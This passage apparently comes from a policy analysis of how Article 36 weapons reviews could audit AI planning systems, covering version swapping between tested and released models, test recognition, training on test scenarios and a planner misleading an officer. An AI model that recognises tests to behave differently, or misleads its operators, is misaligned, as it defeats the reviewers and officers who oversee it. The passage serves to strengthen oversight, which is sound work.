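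Companies can also submit one version of a system for testing and release another. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a public ranking, where it briefly came second, but released a different version. In a weapons review, reviewers could prevent this by checking that the tested and delivered files are identical.

Richard and colleagues recommend replacing broad claims with narrow ones that evidence can support. The claim that a planner is aligned is too broad. A reviewer could more reasonably accept that the planner cannot send coordinates to a weapon without an officer's signed approval, because engineers can test the software that enforces this requirement. The review would still have to consider whether the planner could mislead the officer.

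Article 36 does not bind the developers, who hold most of the audit evidence, so a state would have to demand disclosure in the contract, as for training data and test records, or by national law. It follows from the weaknesses of audits that a reviewer would need at least:

- the exact version that the auditors examined, and every change since;
- the scenarios and all failures, including those that the developer later trained away;
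- whether the developer trained the model on similar scenarios;
- how often the model showed signs of recognising a test.

The United States had an opportunity to add such a requirement in 2026. According to Blycha and colleagues, a presidential memorandum of 5 June ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomy in weapons within 90 days, but by November there was no public evidence that it had done so.

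Suppliers can disclose material to reviewers without publishing it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* argues that published results let users demand lawful systems or avoid unlawful ones. But publishing the test scenarios themselves would make it easier for developers to train on them, deliberately or by accident, and for later models to recognise them. A state could publish the methods and overall results while its reviewers keep the scenarios secret. If a supplier withholds the audit records even from reviewers, the reviewers can take that as a reason to allow only recommendations that staff can check against the original footage.
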